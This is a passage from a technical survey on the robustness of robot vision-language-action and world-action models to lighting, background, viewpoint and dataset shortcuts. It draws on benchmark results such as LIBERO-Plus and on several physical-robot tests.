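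Chapin, Machado and colleagues (2026), in *Spotlighting Task-Relevant Features*, put a pretrained module between the encoder and the policy. The module sorts the image patches into ten "slots", which compete for patches so that each slot ideally describes one object. The policy can then ignore an irrelevant object, such as a mug, by ignoring its slot. Policies with slots were more robust than the alternatives to new lighting, textures and clutter. But in heavy clutter a slot can merge several objects, so the policy can't ignore one without ignoring the others.

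Their results also complicate the earlier finding about robot data. On a real arm, policies using slots trained on everyday photographs had an overall success rate of 48 percent. With slots trained on just one of three robot datasets, the rate was between 26 and 45 percent, but training on all three together raised it to 56 percent. The variety of the data may matter more than how closely it resembles the robot's task.

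Selecting the right patches helps less with lighting than with clutter. Like the masks used with Dreamer, attention can exclude a mug but not the lamplight on the cube. To handle a lighting change, the encoder would have to give the cube's patches similar tokens before and after it. Tsagkas and colleagues averaged their simulated lighting and texture tests together, so it is unclear how much AFA helps with lighting alone.

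## Vision-language-action models tested under changed lighting and backgrounds

The policies in the frozen-encoder experiments each learned one task from at most a few hundred demonstrations. A vision-language-action model learns many tasks in one network, often after training on thousands of hours of robot recordings. Training can also adjust its image encoder, as in OpenVLA, an openly released model from 2024. In the first large test, in 2025, some of these models failed almost completely when the lighting changed, despite their large training sets, while others were barely affected.

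### How LIBERO-Plus changes a scene

Fei, Wang and colleagues (*LIBERO-Plus*, 2025) generated 14,000 altered versions of the 40 simulated tasks in LIBERO, in which a robot arm moves household objects. They removed the versions that all or most of their test models could solve and balanced the rest. The final benchmark has 10,030 versions in seven categories: lighting, background texture, camera viewpoint, the arm's starting pose, object layout, the wording of the instruction, and sensor noise.

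The 1,142 lighting versions change one of four settings in the simulator:

- The diffuse colour, which tints every surface. A pure red setting makes all the objects look reddish.
- The direction of the main light, which changes the shading.
- The strength of the highlights on shiny surfaces.
- Whether the arm and the objects cast shadows at all.

The 1,076 background versions replace the texture of the room (for example, a painted wall becomes brick) or the texture of the table or floor. The new textures come from a collection of 950.

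Fei and colleagues first tested ten models on the unfiltered versions. All the models had learned the tasks in the original scenes. The table gives success rates in percent for five of them. OpenVLA-OFT is a retrained OpenVLA that outputs continuous movements several steps at a time and also receives images from a camera on the robot's wrist.

| Model | Wrist camera | Original scenes | Changed lighting | Changed backgrounds |
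|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | No | 76.5 | 4.4 | 25.3 |
| WorldVLA | No | 79.1 | 29.4 | 14.5 |
| Nora | No | 87.9 | 31.0 | 50.5 |
| OpenVLA-OFT, wrist camera removed | No | 95.3 | 68.2 | 92.5 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | Yes | 97.1 | 85.8 | 92.4 |

OpenVLA and OpenVLA-OFT share the same pretrained network, yet changed lighting lowered OpenVLA's score by 72 points and OpenVLA-OFT's by only 11. New backgrounds lowered WorldVLA's score more than any other model's. WorldVLA also learns to predict the next camera image, so its training, like Dreamer's, rewards recording the background, but it differs from the other models in too many ways to attribute the drop to that alone.

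The better models had more trouble with new camera viewpoints and starting poses than with changed lighting or backgrounds. OpenVLA-OFT succeeded in 59.7 percent of attempts with a new viewpoint and 37.2 percent with a new starting pose. π0 succeeded in 15.8 and 6.6 percent, compared with 79.6 percent under changed lighting. A new starting pose isn't strictly a nuisance, because the arm has to move differently. A new viewpoint leaves the best movement unchanged but shifts everything in the image, as the moving camera did in the Distracting Control Suite.

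### What the wrist camera contributes

Fei and colleagues attribute much of the tolerance of lighting changes to the wrist camera. Removing it from OpenVLA-OFT lowered success under changed lighting from 85.8 to 68.2 percent but didn't change success with new backgrounds. They trained the version without the camera themselves, so differences in training may account for some of the drop. Another version, with both cameras but trained on all of LIBERO's task groups together, scored 91.6 percent under changed lighting, so training alone can shift this score by about six points.

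They also replaced camera images with black frames. Success fell to nearly zero when every camera was blacked out, but three models still succeeded in 43.0, 43.6 and 67.3 percent of attempts when only the external camera was blacked out. A close view of the gripper and the object is therefore often enough to finish a task.

The blackout shows that the wrist view can replace the external one, but the explanation also depends on the wrist view staying stable when the light changes, which the blackout doesn't show. A red lamp tints the wrist image too. In Cowling's test on a real arm, dimming the room darkened the wrist camera's images more than the front camera's.

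Without a wrist camera, OpenVLA-OFT lost only 27 points under changed lighting, while OpenVLA, which has the same single view, lost 72. Something in the retraining besides the wrist camera must have helped, perhaps the continuous actions, but the experiment doesn't separate the possible causes.

### Ignoring the mug without finding the cube

In the layout category, some versions add unfamiliar objects from a list of 416, and others move the object that the robot has to pick up. The added objects lowered success only slightly for π0 and four other models. This looks like progress over the plain-summary policies that failed when a single unfamiliar object appeared.

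But success dropped sharply when the target moved. Fei and colleagues conclude that the models had largely memorised the target's usual position. A policy that reaches for a remembered position will not be distracted by a new mug on the table, but it will also keep reaching for that position after the cube has moved.

Two further tests support the same conclusion. When the researchers left the instruction blank, OpenVLA-OFT did about as well as before on LIBERO's object tasks, but much worse on the long tasks. When they asked for a different object in the same scene, success fell almost to zero. In one case, the instruction named the butter, but the robot picked up the alphabet soup, as it had in training. The scene alone had been enough to determine what to do in LIBERO's object tasks, so the model could learn them without using the instruction.

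Fei and colleagues tested OpenVLA-OFT on pairs of changes, with 2,000 trials for each pair. Performance fell more than multiplying the separate effects of the two changes would predict. The Distracting Control Suite had shown the same pattern four years earlier.

### Scores by late 2026

By October 2026, X-Era AI Lab's *E0.5* (2026) had reached 88.8 percent on the whole benchmark and 98.5 percent under changed lighting. E0.5 is a world-action model, which learns to predict what will happen next along with the robot's actions. It was built from a network that reconstructs three-dimensional shape from photographs. During training, it predicts the depth and shape of the scene at the end of the planned movement, without having to predict the colours of a future image.

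The next table compares it with other models on the final 10,030 versions. The scores for π0.5 come from *CogACT2* (2026). In *RoboSeed*, Ma, Chen and colleagues (2026) retrained ABot-M0 with a different vision-language network and tested it independently of its inventors. *Leap-VLA* (2026) presents a model designed for fast control. FastWAM is a world-action model built on a video generator.

| Model | Scores from | Lighting | Background | Camera viewpoint | Starting pose | Overall |
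|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | Fei and colleagues | 8.1 | 34.8 | 0.8 | 3.5 | 15.6 |
| FastWAM | *E0.5* | 82.0 | 55.5 | 16.0 | 46.3 | 52.6 |
| π0 | Fei and colleagues | 85.0 | 81.4 | 13.8 | 6.0 | 53.6 |
| Leap-VLA | *Leap-VLA* | 53.5 | 55.6 | 77.2 | 68.4 | 69.2 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | Fei and colleagues | 88.7 | 93.3 | 56.4 | 31.9 | 69.6 |
| ABot-M0, retrained | Ma and colleagues | 94.9 | 94.1 | 65.7 | 60.8 | 80.0 |
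| π0.5 | *CogACT2* | 96.2 | 94.1 | 78.4 | 73.6 | 84.4 |
| E0.5 | *E0.5* | 98.5 | 95.5 | 84.4 | 83.7 | 88.8 |
| OpenVLA-OFT, trained with altered scenes | Fei and colleagues | 94.9 | 93.9 | 92.8 | 30.3 | 79.5 |

Only the last model was trained on altered scenes. Fei and colleagues replayed LIBERO's demonstrations with new lights, textures, viewpoints, extra objects and noise, kept more than 20,000 successful recordings, and continued training the model on them. This additional training raised its success rate with new viewpoints from 55.6 to 92.8 percent. Success under new lighting, where there was little room to improve, rose only from 92.7 to 94.9 percent. Success from new starting poses rose from 21.7 to 30.3 percent, even though the recordings included none.

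The other models learned the tasks from unaltered scenes, but their earlier training differed greatly. π0.5 had trained on about 10,000 hours of robot data. E0.5 had trained on no robot data before LIBERO and used no image augmentation on LIBERO. E0.5's score is the clearest evidence that a policy trained in one set of simulated scenes can handle new lighting in the same simulator.

The leading models now differ little under changed lighting and backgrounds. *StellaVLA* (2026), whose model reached 85.1 percent overall, describes both categories as nearly saturated. Leap-VLA is an exception, failing in nearly half of the versions with new lighting even though it beats OpenVLA-OFT on camera viewpoints by more than 20 points. Its designers think it relies on geometry and motion to find things but has overfitted to the colours and brightness of its training images.

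Larger models also handled lighting changes better, at least under one training recipe. *What Makes an Efficient VLA?* (2026) combined three sizes of vision network with three sizes of language network and trained all nine models in the same way. The smallest pair succeeded in 53.3 percent of the lighting versions and the largest in 88.7 percent. Enlarging only the language network raised success to 84.3 percent, while enlarging only the vision network raised it to 77.1 percent.

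### How far to trust the differences

Most groups test each altered scene once. With 1,142 lighting versions and success rates near 96 percent, chance can easily produce a gap of a point or more between two equally good models. The overall scores are more precise, but they depend on who runs the test. *ΔWAM* (2026) lists π0 at 53.6 percent from the original study and at 69.4 percent in a rerun. With new camera viewpoints, π0 scored 13.8 percent in the original study and 61.0 percent in the rerun.

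ΔWAM's reported total of 87.8 percent, close to E0.5's, is also hard to interpret because the model's seven category scores average about 82.8 percent when weighted by the number of versions in each category. Under changed lighting, it scores 86.8 percent, well below π0.5 and E0.5.

We can learn more about causes from comparisons within one group. In *Vision-Language-Action or World-Action?*, Yu, Li and colleagues (2026) kept the design of two world-action models fixed and changed only the training signal. They used a fixed sample of 1,506 altered scenes, so their scores aren't directly comparable with those above. The table gives overall success in percent.

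| Training signal besides the actions | FastWAM design | ImageWAM design |
|---|---|---|
| None | 45.6 | 61.4 |
| Generate the future images | 55.3 | 65.3 |
| Predict features of the future images | 64.5 | 80.0 |

Generating future images helped both designs, so having to redraw the scene isn't harmful in itself here, but predicting features helped more. That advantage may not come from avoiding pixels, as it seemed to in the world models that dropped reconstruction, because the best features to predict in the FastWAM design were the compressed code of the image itself, which still records its appearance. Timing also mattered in the ImageWAM design, where predicting features of the present image gave 69.7 percent, about ten points less than predicting those of future images.

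E0.5 produced a similar result on RoboTwin, a simulator for two-armed robots. The model was trained on clean scenes and tested in scenes with random textures, lighting and clutter. A version that predicted the future shape of the scene succeeded in 29.4 percent of the random scenes, compared with 16.6 percent for one that reconstructed the present shape.

Plain image augmentation made an even bigger difference. Randomly altering the training images and blending pairs of them raised FastWAM from 1.9 to 48.4 percent in the random scenes and E0.5 from 46.6 to 79.9 percent. The headline RoboTwin comparison, 79.9 against 1.9 percent, is therefore between E0.5 with augmentation and FastWAM without it. When both models use the same augmentation, E0.5 leads by 31.5 points.

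Models can also be repaired after training. *Label-free Self-repair of Visual Fragility in World Action Models* (2026) introduces ROOT, a repair method that needs no labelled data. On 289 long tasks with new backgrounds, ROOT raised the success rate of the Faster-WAM model from 35.3 to 61.2 percent without clearly harming performance in the starting-pose and noise categories. Other repairs with the same training budget helped less with backgrounds and harmed performance in other categories.

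### How separate datasets create a shortcut

Large robot models often train on recordings pooled from many laboratories. The largest open collection, Open X-Embodiment, has more than a million. Xing, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies*, examined 27 of its sub-datasets and found two problems. The images within each sub-dataset are very alike, and the sub-datasets hardly overlap. Each laboratory has its own table, camera positions and list of tasks.

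In simulation, three policies trained on the collection were told to put a spoon on a towel, a task that occurs in one sub-dataset. All three instead kept picking up a can of Coke, a task that occurs only in another sub-dataset.

Suppose that one laboratory always pushes a cube on a white table and another always opens a drawer on a wooden table, and that both contribute the same number of recordings. The instruction tells the policy what to do, but so does the table. Xing and colleagues measure the strength of this link between the task $u$ and the irrelevant factor $v$ with a normalised form of mutual information:

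$$\bar{I}(u,v) = \frac{2\,I(u;v)}{H(u) + H(v)}$$

$H$ is the entropy, the average number of bits needed to identify the task or the table. The measure is 0 if the table gives no information about the task and 1 if each determines the other. In each of the four ways of recording the data below, every combination within a laboratory is equally common.

| What the two laboratories record | $I(u;v)$ | $H(u)$ | $H(v)$ | $\bar{I}$ |
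|---|---|---|---|---|
| One task and one table each | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Four tasks and four tables each, none shared | 1 | 3 | 3 | 0.33 |
| One table each, one task of their own and one shared task | 0.5 | 1.5 | 1 | 0.4 |
| Both tasks on both tables | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The second row is a case of their first theorem. If the laboratories share no tasks and no tables, then $\bar{I} = 4/(C+4)$, where $C$ is the sum of the entropies of tasks and tables within each laboratory. With four tasks and four tables in each laboratory, $C = 8$ and the link is one third. The table still determines the laboratory, so the mutual information stays at one bit. But each table now leaves four possible tasks, so a policy that ignores the instruction will guess right only a quarter of the time. In the third row, a single shared task has nearly as large an effect.

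This is another case of observational overfitting, with whole laboratories in place of the training films behind the cart. Observational overfitting alone doesn't explain why a policy would follow the table when the instruction is just as informative. Xing and colleagues suggest that networks learn large, simple differences first. Two laboratories look very different, while their instructions are short sentences about similar actions. In the cart example, two equally large features had equal influence after training. If the misleading feature is three times as large, the same gradient descent gives it nine tenths of the influence.

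### Breaking the link

Xing and colleagues tested the theory on LIBERO with two artificial sub-datasets, using camera viewpoint instead of background as the irrelevant factor. Each sub-dataset paired its own viewpoints with its own object positions and instructions. The test swapped these pairings, so a policy that followed the viewpoint would perform the wrong task.

When each set covered a narrow range of viewpoints and the sets were far apart, the policies relied entirely on the shortcut and never succeeded. They could succeed when the researchers widened the range within each set or moved the sets closer together. This held for a small model trained from scratch and for π0, which had already trained on large robot datasets. More varied object positions didn't stop a policy that received no instructions from relying on the shortcut, probably because it had no other way to tell which object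 mattered.

More variety can also hurt performance. When the researchers raised the number of viewpoints from two to ten but gave each task its own viewpoint, the small model's success on the swapped pairs dropped to zero, because each viewpoint now identified a single task. Repainting a laboratory table before each new task would cause the same problem.

They then trained π0 on a real arm with two objects, each recorded from only one of two viewpoints. The next table shows the results when they swapped the viewpoints. The shortcut score measures how strongly the robot tended to perform the task paired with the viewpoint in training.

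| Training data | Shortcut score | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Two objects, one viewpoint each | 0.6 | 0.20 |
| With a third object recorded from both viewpoints | 0 | 0.75 |
| With generated images from the other viewpoint | 0.15 | 0.55 |

The third object works like the shared task in the laboratory example. It gave the robot two possible tasks from either viewpoint, so the robot had to use the instruction, and it continued to do so with the original objects. The generated images need no new recordings, but they helped less. For existing data, Xing and colleagues also swapped objects between images from different scenes, which reduced the shortcut in simulation and on the real robot.

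None of these experiments identifies which shortcuts a model has learned from the full collection, and the remedies have so far worked only on small datasets. The researchers advise keeping some factors fixed and varying the important ones independently, which they think the makers of π0.5 already did.

### Real lamps and real cameras

Tests of lighting on physical robots are much smaller, and their results are less encouraging. *VLA-REPLICA* (2026) describes a standard box with its own lamps for testing robot arms. With the lamps off, only the room's ceiling lights remained. ACT, a small policy that learns from demonstrations, folded a towel in nine of 15 attempts (60 percent) with the lamps on and one of 15 (7 percent) with them off. π0.5 was more robust but did worse on all three tasks.

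Dim light can cause sudden failure. *E-VLA* (2026) tested a pick-and-place policy that used ordinary camera images with a 10-millisecond exposure. The scores include half credit for picking up the object.

| Brightness (lux) | 75 | 40 | 35 | 30 | 25 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score (%) | 100 | 80 | 70 | 35 | 0 | 0 |

Cowling's policies still worked at 45 lux, probably because of automatic exposure, so we can't judge how hard a test is from the room's brightness unless we also know the camera settings.

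Coloured light is especially a problem when colour identifies the object. In *ThinkingVLA* (2026), lamps of five colours clearly lowered the success of every method on two tasks that involved finding specific blocks. Training a model to ignore the lamp may not be a safe solution, because robustness to illumination can leave these models "blind to color", according to the subtitle of *Lights, Camera, Malfunction* (2026). Colour jitter carries the same risk.

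Other tests changed several things at once or compared only a few models:

- *A Vision-Language-Action-Critic Model for Robotic Real-World Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports an average success rate of 3 percent for π0 under changed lighting on a real robot, and 57 percent for its own model, VLAC.
- *CLAP* (2026) changed the tablecloth, the lighting and the objects. Its own model averaged 70.0 percent, π0.5 56.7 and UniVLA 16.7. The paper suspects that UniVLA did badly because its training reconstructs visual details that have nothing to do with the action.
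- In *DAM-VLA* (2026), an older model called CogACT succeeded in 65.7 percent of attempts in familiar scenes and 60.0 percent with new backgrounds, objects and distractors. With 80 attempts in all, that difference could be chance.

The four light settings in LIBERO-Plus change only the scene and leave out most of what a real camera does in poor light. A camera has to expose for longer, which blurs movement, or amplify the signal, which adds grain, or else record a dark picture. It may also shift the colours as it corrects for the lamp. The benchmark includes blur in a separate noise category, along with fog and distorting glass, but that category doesn't include grain. Since combined changes are harder than single ones, a dim room that brings darkness, blur and grain together could be much harder than the lighting tests.

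The benchmark also averages success over a set of lights, and success under the worst light may be far lower. *Lights, Camera, Malfunction* searched in simulation for the spotlight setting that most harmed performance. OpenVLA's success on one group of LIBERO tasks fell from 84.0 to 1.6 percent. OpenVLA was already fragile under ordinary lighting changes, so we can't infer from this result how the models of late 2026 would fare.

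E0.5's tests on physical robots varied the objects and their arrangement but not the lighting, so there is no physical result yet to compare with its 98.5 percent in simulation. π0.5, which scored 96.2 percent in simulation, was tested on a real robot under changed lighting in the ΔWAM experiments. When the robot had to move ingredients, π0.5 completed an average of 73 percent of the task in normal light, 53 percent in red light and 10 percent in green light, though with only three attempts in each.
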